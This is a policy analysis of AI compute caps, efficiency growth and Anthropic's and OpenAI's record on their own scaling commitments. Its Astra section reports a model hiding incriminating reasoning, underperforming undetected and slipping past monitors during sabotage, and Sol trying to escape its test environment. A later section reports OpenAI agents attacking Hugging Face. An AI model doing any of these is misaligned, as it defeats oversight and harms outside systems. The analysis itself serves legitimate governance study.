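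The model is also relevant to the objection that caps protect incumbents. When its firms pace themselves, the leader may wait while the firm behind keeps racing until it catches up. But the model has only two firms, so no firm is outside the rule, and it leaves out overhang, because a firm that resumes after a pause goes no faster than before. It also normally assumes that each firm can see the other's capabilities. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities until release, slowing down becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

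A rule for American companies cannot bind Chinese ones, as President Trump and other opponents point out. Amodei accepts that an agreement with China would need "ironclad verifiability" or limits loose enough that cheating would not threaten a country's survival. Protesters in San Francisco instead demanded that the head of every major AI company commit to a pause if every other major company in the world credibly does the same (Sloan, 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). This protects a company from pausing alone, but if one major company refuses, nobody has to stop.

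### What would persuade the critics

These critics mostly state objections rather than tests, but the objections imply what a successful cap would look like. Cohere would want evidence that models above a threshold really are riskier than those below it. It suggests combining several measures, setting common standards for counting operations, and replacing fixed numbers with a threshold based on the top scores on regularly updated benchmarks. Such a threshold could identify models for inspection but could not serve as a cap, because some model will always have the top score, however safe it is.

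Kapoor and Narayanan's main objection would lose much of its force if a cap widened the gap between the best models and those anyone can get from a few months to several years, without requiring ever stricter controls on research and publication. They also demand more justification for rules based on anticipated harm, especially where a less restrictive measure would work. With Bommasani, they plan to test repeatedly whether AI can do open-ended AI research, to get early warning of AI that improves itself. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. If agents later succeed, the case for slowing down would be stronger, though the researchers have not promised to support a cap in that case.

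Karpf's standard is easier to check, because it depends only on whether a government punishes a company that breaks the limit. The smaller developers would judge a cap by its effect on the market. If companies six months behind the leaders caught up under the cap and won customers from them, it would be hard to argue that it had been written to benefit the incumbents.

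## How quickly a fixed compute limit stops limiting capability

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from each unit of training compute. It rises when researchers find a better model design, cleaner data or a training procedure that wastes fewer operations. How long a fixed compute cap stays useful depends on how fast efficiency grows, and estimates of that growth range from a factor of 1 per year (no gain) to a factor of 60.

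### Estimates of the yearly gain

The most familiar estimate is from Ho and colleagues, who found in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language model performance had been falling by a factor of about 3 a year. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the factor at about 6, with a range of 1 to 50. The same month, MIRI estimated that the compute needed to match a capability some model already has falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

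Matching a capability is easier than reaching it first, because the follower knows it is possible, can copy published methods and can train on the stronger model's answers. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies, now six to seven months behind American ones, would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. The estimates also differ in what they count as capability. Measures of how well a model predicts text leave out gains from later training stages, while benchmark scores include them.

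MIRI's rate is therefore the better guide when models above the cap already have the dangerous capability and others can learn from them. A slower rate seems more appropriate for a capability that no model has yet, because nobody trains a larger model that others could learn from if everyone obeys the cap.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the threefold figure is out of date, at least inside the leading companies. METR studied Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and found that the company's scores on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

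A rough calculation converts this speedup into a yearly efficiency gain. It assumes that the index rises with the logarithm of the product of compute and efficiency, and that before the change compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, for a combined fifteenfold. Progress at 1.9 times the old speed then means a combined gain of 15^1.9, or about 172-fold a year. If compute still grew only fivefold, efficiency must have improved about 34-fold. Across METR's interval, the efficiency gain ranges from 12-fold to 390-fold.

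The starting rates may not fit Anthropic, and the result combines all training stages, so 34 is only a sign that the old figure may be much too low. Outsiders also can't check the cause very well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

OpenAI's figures, from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, are harder to interpret. They track how well its models predict the next token, or fragment of text, in material the models have not seen. A lower log-perplexity, or loss, means better predictions. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156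 a year afterwards. An improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years at the old rate and about six months at the new one.

Loss also falls when a company uses more compute, so this does not measure efficiency. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), offers a mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute in a few months. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company mainly credits long-term research and investment in compute, and automation only in part. If gw is right, the new slope will not last. The episode would also be a real example of the overhang that worries critics of caps, because two years of accumulated progress arrived in about half a year.

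### The useful life of a cap

If efficiency improves by the same factor every year, the compute needed for a dangerous capability shrinks by that factor until it reaches the cap. That takes

years = ln(compute now needed for the dangerous capability / cap) / ln(yearly efficiency factor)

The table gives the result for several gaps between the cap and the compute that the capability now needs.

| Compute now needed, as a multiple of the cap | 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 16 times a year | 60 times a year |
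|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 10,000 | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 3.3 years | 2.2 years |

If the dangerous capability now takes 10^27 FLOP, the 10^24 ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose would have a gap of 1,000, and the 10^25 ceiling of Al Ramiah and colleagues a gap of 100. The 10^27 ceilings of Miotti and Aguirre would have no gap, so they would offer no protection even on the first day. Each tenfold reduction in a cap adds about two years of protection at the slowest rate in the table and less than seven months at the fastest.

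Nobody knows how much compute the capability requires, which is the first number in the formula. If the true requirement is 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^27, the stricter cap lasts 1.3 years instead of 3.9, assuming sixfold progress per year. The rate of progress is also uncertain. Across Epoch AI's range for it, a cap set a thousand times below the requirement could last anywhere from 1.8 years to forever.

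The formula also assumes that a new method saves the same share of compute in a run of any size. Some methods save much more in large runs than in small ones. Past estimates come from years when the largest runs were also growing, so part of the measured gain may depend on that growth and be unavailable to developers held at 10^24 FLOP. Some abilities may also require a minimum amount of compute, whatever the method. Either effect would make a low cap last longer than the table suggests.

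AI systems that speed up research would make it fail sooner. So would any route to capability that the cap does not count.

### Whether a cap slows the research that defeats it

A compute cap might slow the progress that makes it obsolete, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines this by looking at 36 pre-training improvements that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many of the improvements would have fitted under a given cap.

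Most of the 36 improvements required little compute. All the experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could now perform in a little over a day. Nine of the improvements needed hardly any operations because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can confirm the result without training a whole model. Some of these nine still need many chips. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training among processors, took hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

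Capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the algorithmic improvements, as would a limit of eight H100s. Both limits are far stricter than the ceilings in the treaty proposals. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The result is better evidence about the number of ideas than about the pace of progress, because Barnett did not measure how much compute each improvement saved. The half that took more compute to develop may have saved more. Even if all the improvements were equally valuable, losing half would double the time a cap remains useful, since the logarithm of the yearly gain would be half as large.

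He notes biases in both directions. Papers leave out failed experiments, and other researchers often have to confirm a method at a larger scale before anyone relies on it. But scientists on a tight budget would run smaller tests, stop bad ones earlier and look for ideas that suit small models. The study also excludes secret methods at the leading companies and everything after pre-training.

Research requires increasing amounts of compute, which should make caps more effective over time. Among the improvements that needed substantial compute, the total compute used rose by a factor of 2.5 a year. If that continued to 2028, half of such improvements would take more than 10^24 FLOP to develop, and a cap at that level might slow this research.

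Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives research compute a much larger role. METR attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips, and that AI's share falls below half once this is taken into account. He uses a model in which

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

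With a tenth of the research compute and the same labour, progress would run at 35 percent of its former speed. A cap that would have lasted 3.9 years would then last almost 11. But if AI also made the labour ten times as productive, progress would be about a quarter faster than before the cut. Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model already report being 12 times as productive, though this comes from informal polls and interviews.

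Barnett and Tadepalli can both be right, because one good idea needs little compute but finding it may take hundreds of failed experiments. A ceiling on the size of a training run barely affects this search, since a company can use the same chips for smaller runs. Limits on the share of compute that goes to research, such as those of Larsen and Dean, restrict the whole search.

### The case for restricting research itself

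If limits on chips can't hold back new methods, the remaining option is to restrict the research directly. Barnett thinks compute caps need the support of legal rules on research, and the draft treaty he later co-wrote includes a research ban. Hardware limits could not replace that ban, because about half of the improvements in his data needed no more than eight H100s, and the draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Enforcement would have to rely on people, employers and publications.

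Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give another reason to restrict the research, which is to prevent an overhang of unused methods. They would support a limit on pre-training much more strongly if it included this restriction.

Even an imperfect restriction of this kind would make a cap last longer. If it reduced the yearly efficiency gain from sixfold to threefold, a cap with a thousandfold gap would last 6.3 years instead of 3.9. But it would also stop useful work, since a method that reduces the compute a dangerous model needs usually does the same for a medical or educational one. A publication ban would slow the spread of new ideas, but it could also leave regulators knowing less about how far efficiency had advanced, which they need to know to set the cap.

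### Capability that a FLOP count misses

Pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, according to an analysis by Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind. Companies have since moved much of their effort away from pre-training. In early 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws around the world relied on an assumption about pre-training that was starting to fail.

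Reinforcement learning most clearly shows that a model's ability can rise much more than its training compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero solved 10 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition before reinforcement learning and 71 percent after 8,000 steps of it. Counting this training would have raised the model's compute total by only about 20 percent over pre-training. To reflect the gain in ability, a rule would have to give reinforcement learning operations more weight than others, and nobody has established the right weights.

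In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. If a student takes 10^24 FLOP to train and its teacher took 3 × 10^25, the student is far below a 10^25 ceiling unless the teacher's compute is also counted. If every developer obeys the cap, no new teacher can exceed it, so distillation is mainly dangerous when stronger models are available from before the cap or from countries outside it.

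Developers can also train a model on text written by another model, or fine-tune a finished model. After training, they can give the model software tools and let it compute for longer on each answer. A count of training operations doesn't cover either of these later changes, however carefully regulators define it.

| Route | How a rule could count it | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | add the teacher's training and the compute it spends on teaching | one teacher may serve hundreds of students |
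| Text written by other models | add the compute used to generate it | models also filter data and build whole practice environments |
| Reuse and fine-tuning | carry the original model's total over to every later version | the first developer may never have published its total |
| Reinforcement learning | include it, with extra weight, along with the models that grade the answers | the right weight is unknown and may change |
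| Longer computation and tools at the time of use | limit or monitor inference separately | ordinary customers use the same chips |

If all the compute behind a teacher model counts toward each of its students, a small, harmless model that translates menus could exceed a cap meant for frontier systems. Regulators could exempt such models after testing them, but the cap would then depend on the capability tests it was supposed to make unnecessary.

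These routes can considerably shorten the time a cap lasts. Heim and Koessler estimate that later improvements are worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, so a thousandfold gap may effectively be only 50- to 200-fold. With sixfold progress a year, the cap would then last 2.2 to 3.0 years instead of 3.9. Some of the faster efficiency estimates already include such gains, so applying the full adjustment to those estimates would count the gains twice.

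### Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish of Anthropic stated that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP. On 5 December, *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026), a report by the Chinese newswire 财联社, attributed the same claim to Anthropic, adding that some of these models advanced the frontier. The report does not independently confirm the claim.

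The claim is plausible. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million hours on an H100, which would cost some $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. In a 2025 note quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, the business professor Ethan Mollick said Anthropic had told him that Claude Sonnet 3.7 cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 10^26 FLOP model. Anthropic expected later models to be much bigger, but they could have grown several times over and still stayed below 10^26 FLOP. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of a current frontier run at $500 million, which would pay for more than 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so Anthropic's runs would have to be unusually cheap by that standard.

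The statement also applies only to "most" models, and only to released ones. METR found three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. The total also depends on whether Anthropic counts reinforcement learning, generated data and any teacher models. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical means of checking the compute figures that companies report.

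If McCandlish is right, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some of the best in the world. California's trigger threshold, or a federal one at the same level, would not cover them either unless it counted more of the compute used to develop them. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 might still cover them, but Ansari notes that Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26, which could exempt many of these models from the extra duties.

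### What it costs to keep lowering the limit

Supporters of caps reply that regulators can lower the cap as methods improve. To hold capability steady, regulators would have to divide the cap each year by that year's efficiency gain. If efficiency tripled every year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. If efficiency grew sixfold every year, it would have to fall to about 4.6 × 10^21.

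Each reduction in the cap lowers the number of chips needed to break it in a given time. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP at the cautious speed used earlier. After three years of reductions, the same cluster could break the cap in 67 days if progress is threefold a year, or in just over eight days if it is sixfold. To keep the time at five years, inspectors would have to monitor single H100s after about two and a half years at the slower rate, or a year and a half at the faster one. They already struggle to find sites with a thousand H100s.

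Lowering the cap would also burden legitimate users. Training runs that were legal one year would need an exemption the next, and a laboratory might have to abandon a medical model halfway through development. Each reduction would give more people a reason to oppose the cap.

A cap meant to hold back an ability has to come down over time, but regulators have reason to raise the trigger thresholds in existing law as the frontier moves up, because those thresholds are meant to single out the largest models. The EU can change its threshold, but Ansari notes that the AI Act contains no formula for doing so automatically. A formula for lowering a cap would spare regulators a political fight over every cut, provided they knew the right rate. If they assumed threefold progress a year and the true figure was sixfold, the most capable legal model would still gain as much each year as if its developer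 had doubled its compute.

Epoch AI doubts that adjusting the compute limit would be enough. Periodic updates could account for better pre-training, but they cannot keep up with new training stages whose effect on capability nobody understands well.

A limit on perplexity would avoid some of this work, because a more efficient training method would bring a company to the limit sooner instead of letting it train a more capable model within the limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. He considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but it does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think existing pre-trained models may already be good enough for later training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build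 more capable systems despite the limit.

A company could also make a model appear less capable than it is by raising its log-perplexity. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives each correct token, so a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, however capable it otherwise is. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but they might miss a subtler one.

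Whatever the measure, regulators who wait for tests to show that the compute limit is too high will act late, because at least one developer will already have trained a model with the unwanted capability. A lower limit would apply only to models trained later.

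## Whether companies have kept the limits they set themselves

Rost argues that the rules that apply in practice to the most capable AI systems are their developers' voluntary commitments. These are mostly capability caps, and their weakness is that the company bound by a cap can also rewrite it. Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough about their limits for outsiders to compare what each company promised with what it did.

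### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement to the British government, called this "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modeled loosely on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Each level paired capabilities with the safeguards they required. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that test for early signs of self-replication. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to have security strong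 enough that criminals were unlikely to steal the model's weights and even a state could do so only at significant expense.

Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is the number of training operations adjusted for better methods. The tests were meant to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model just below the warning level could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be at only about two-thirds of the dangerous level.

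If a model triggered the warning and the safeguards for the next level were not ready, Anthropic had to stop training it. The company could resume once it had shown that the test was too cautious or had put the safeguards in place. If the model had already passed the danger level, executives had to lock down its weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

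According to a footnote in the policy, it would not be acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did. The company could imagine loosening the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. The board could make ordinary changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

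### Small breaches and frequent revisions

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance after the first year, and its log of the policy's versions lists four shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced the policy's autonomy tasks without amending the policy, which was ambiguous about whether an amendment was required. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic also had not designed the tests in one field to establish the sixfold margin.

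These were minor violations at most, and Anthropic judged that they created minimal risk. But the next version of the policy relaxed both requirements the company had missed, doubling the testing interval to six months and dropping the sixfold margin. Anthropic had respectable reasons, since frequent testing left less time to improve the tests and nobody could predict the right margin with confidence.

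Later revisions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* both tightened and loosened it. The table lists the main changes, taken from the policy's text and the changelog in its July 2026 version.

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Longer testing interval; no fixed margin; signs of self-replication lead to more tests, not automatically to safeguards | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; Anthropic must argue that a model is far from each threshold |
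| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next level before building models at the current one | New threshold for models that help state weapons programs |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Duty to delay applies only in certain competitive situations | Risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |
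| 3.2, April 2026 | None | The Trust may request outside review and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fewer employees see fully unredacted reports; narrower threshold for automated research | Anthropic must disclose each time it redacts a public report |

Anthropic loosened two of these terms shortly before they would have mattered. It first applied its level 3 safeguards in May 2025. Two months earlier, it had dropped its promise to define the next level's tests first. In May it also narrowed the security standard, arguing that the threats at level 3 did not depend much on insiders stealing a model.

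But the policy did change what Anthropic built. By 2025 the company could no longer show that its models posed little biological risk. It applied the stricter safeguards even though it could not show that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and describes the burden on its operations as reasonable. The capability cap worked as intended in this case, where the company could comply by adding safeguards.

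### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

The next levels would have been much harder to meet. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the next threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like, and two weeks later it replaced the policy.

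Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". The previous version (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

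The two lists differ most for models that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security projects, keep and analyze detailed logs of its AI development, test its models' behavior and publish what it finds. It could do all of this and still have a model that is not safe enough by its own recommendation.

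Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, it could not clearly tell from its tests when a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards it had envisaged, such as security that could withstand the most capable intelligence agencies. The research organization RAND considers that level of security "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

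A collective action problem lay behind these reasons. Anthropic argued in 2026 that if one careful company stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This may well be true, but Anthropic had already considered rivals with dangerous models in its first policy, and had refused to treat them as an excuse. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk that others already create. If that argument plays a major role in a decision, Anthropic must explain it publicly and get approval from the board and the Trust.

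Anthropic also acknowledged that no company had yet been in the position of stopping while others carried on. It gave up the promise before any rival had put it in that position, because it expected that keeping the promise would badly hurt the company. This is withdrawal, one of the four ways a cap can fail. Anthropic publicly announced and explained the change, but did not rely on the emergency exception in its first policy.

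Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two cases. If it has, or will soon have, a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong safety case or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk of catastrophe, it will wait until it has contained the risk as well as they have. Neither duty applies when several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to continue is strongest.

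*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research center GovAI, favored honesty about constraints over a promise the company would not keep. It also welcomed the new reports, though these still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The case for honesty is strong if Anthropic was bound to break the promise anyway. But Anthropic removed its promise to stop for cases where rivals don't stop, which is when such a promise is most useful.

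Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. By July, its policy said it "would strongly consider pausing" even where no commitment requires it. Anthropic can't violate such a clause, so the clause doesn't work as a limit.

The threshold that activates the remaining duties has also changed. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, Anthropic specified that this meant faster growth in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. The July version added that a model does not cross the threshold if it only keeps progress from slowing down, even if progress would be much slower without it. Anthropic says it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that this has been hard to define.

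METR later found that capability at Anthropic had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which is close to a doubling of the rate, and the margin of error includes a doubling. METR compared two recent periods, so its figure does not show whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold. The answer can depend heavily on how Anthropic words that threshold, which it revises every few months.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

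OpenAI wrote its exception into the rules in advance. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds for each. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

Fortune reported that critics had focused on one sentence in the framework's announcement. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework itself is stricter. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival has released such a system. It may then lower its safeguards only if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledges the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

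The last condition sets a minimum level of safeguards, but that minimum depends on the least careful company. Suppose one developer releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards. A second could lower its safeguards to slightly above that level, and a third with the same clause could then follow the second. Each could argue that it added little to an already high risk. The conditions make such a decline slower and more visible. OpenAI's public case for releasing its most dangerous model did not rely on the clause.

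### Astra and the rule to halt

That model was GPT-6 Astra. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model that is Critical in cybersecurity until it has specified the safeguards and security controls such a model needs. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

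In early August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack on the computer running it. The model also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control. By 1 September OpenAI had designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after deciding on 7 August that the model might be Critical.

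Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions at first. OpenAI planned to extend them later through Daybreak Blue, a program for people who defend computer systems. The framework lists restricting access to trusted users among the safeguards a company can rely on, so this part of the release followed its terms.

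Whether OpenAI also obeyed the instruction to halt depends on when the duty to halt began. OpenAI stopped some of Astra's training for two weeks and held back larger runs for longer, but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. If the duty began on 7 August, this was a partial halt at best. OpenAI could reply that the duty begins only when a model has reached the threshold, and that a model forecast to reach it needs only additional safeguards. That is a fair reading of the framework, but under it the halt never took effect as a separate step, because on the day OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, it also announced that the model's safeguards were good enough for release.

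When OpenAI published the framework, it contained no standard for Critical safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described a revision as future work, and neither of OpenAI's main statements on the release announces one. Those statements describe the safeguards OpenAI had built, but outsiders can't compare those safeguards with a standard that OpenAI set before it knew which model would have to meet it.

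The evidence for the safeguards is substantial but mixed. In tests of whether the models could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers are meant to catch what the model doesn't refuse. OpenAI also tested whether a model given a very hard task would break into the surrounding systems instead of solving it. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to break in in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did.

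OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage. The framework suggests that if a model can undermine its safeguards, the company's argument for those safeguards should hold despite that ability. OpenAI responds that these results come mainly from tests in which the model was told to evade the monitors, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol.

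OpenAI judged that it had met the release condition, and the framework requires only OpenAI's own judgement. The published evidence doesn't establish a violation, but it shows that a company can comply with a rule to halt without stopping for long if it also decides when the rule starts to apply and what satisfies it.

### What led to the pauses of August 2026

The two-week pause followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. Hundreds of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills took part in the attack. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 95 percent of them ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on Sol. Astra was not involved. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it happened and has since deactivated the unreleased model.

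OpenAI first stopped its research models from running wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited form of code execution fairly quickly and then examined each type of work separately. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened the isolation of its test environments and extended its monitoring. Fortune called this a pause in new model training, which is broader than what OpenAI said it had stopped.

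| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Research models running with code execution or internet tools | Varied by type of work | Approval of each type under new security controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
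| Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on 1 September | Not yet ended |

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack and because early evidence suggested that Astra might be Critical. The second reason shows that the framework influenced the company's decision. But in its September account, OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the attack. No capability threshold had stopped the models involved before they broke into another company's systems.

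One reason is that OpenAI had put its strongest protections elsewhere. Based on tests it ran afterwards, the company believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. Its monitoring of research had focused on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. The framework mainly governs release, which can leave the company exposed during testing. It does require safeguards against misaligned models for large-scale internal deployment at the High level, but it is unclear whether a test counts as deployment.

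OpenAI's agents had already attacked an outside company, so nobody inside OpenAI had to argue that they might. But incidents are an unreliable substitute for a limit, because the pause comes only after the harm, and only if someone notices clear evidence of it.

The two-week pause was short, about a twelfth of the six-month lead over Chinese companies that it put at risk, though OpenAI's American rivals are closer. The delays were expensive, so the decision was more than symbolic. But OpenAI could always resume by building better isolation and monitoring, and it decided for itself when that work was good enough. The safety cases described earlier might hold such decisions to a stricter standard before a run starts.

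Anthropic's experience in 2025 was similar, since better safeguards let it keep a capable model on the market. Keeping the promise it withdrew would have taken an open-ended amount of work, because nobody knew how to build some of the required protections. This record suggests that a company can keep its own limit when doing so takes a known amount of engineering work, but it gives little reason to expect a company to stop for a year, or indefinitely, while its competitors continue. The evidence covers only two companies and a handful of decisions, so it cannot show how much the outcomes depended on the length of the stop and how much on the people in charge.

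### Checks on compliance

Scoring many companies' promises against their conduct would give a better answer. Rost's study instead rates the design of six arrangements for governing AI, from American rules on sentencing software to the companies' voluntary commitments. He asks the same six questions about each arrangement and rates each answer as strong, adequate, strained or failing. Because the ratings concern design, the voluntary commitments could score badly even if every company kept them.

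Rost considers the companies' commitments the weakest institutional design in his sample. Across all the arrangements he studied, legitimacy and people's power to contest decisions came under strain more consistently than the ability to correct an AI system. He made all the ratings himself and offers the patterns as hypotheses for others to test. The companies also govern the most capable systems in the sample, so he can't separate the effect of weak institutions from the difficulty of overseeing advanced AI.

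His test of accountability is whether outsiders can see what a company does, whether a competent body can demand an explanation, and whether that body can impose consequences. By this standard, the Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices is strong, because the agency can recall a product or withdraw its permission. Anthropic's risk reports help with the first condition, and its outside reviews help partly with the second. But neither its policy nor OpenAI's framework gives an outsider the power to stop a model.

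Anthropic has promised to commission a review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewers will check whether it followed the main procedures, not whether the results were safe. They could catch a late test or a missing report, but would not assess a decision to continue with a dangerous model. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September 2026 would see more, because they would have access much like an employee's. They would also report incidents as they happened, which could have shortened the week in which OpenAI did not know about the attack.

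### Why joint limits are harder than single ones

A company can adopt embedded evaluators on its own, and Anthropic committed to do so. The next step in Amodei's proposal needs several companies to agree. They might set checkpoints at which a model with a certain dangerous ability must pass specified safety tests before development continues. They might also limit training compute, the design of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI.

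This would address Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its promise to pause, but it could break American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to slow the development of AI could count as a restriction on output. Courts treat a bare agreement to restrict output as illegal in itself. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks even a compelling safety justification would probably not make it legal.

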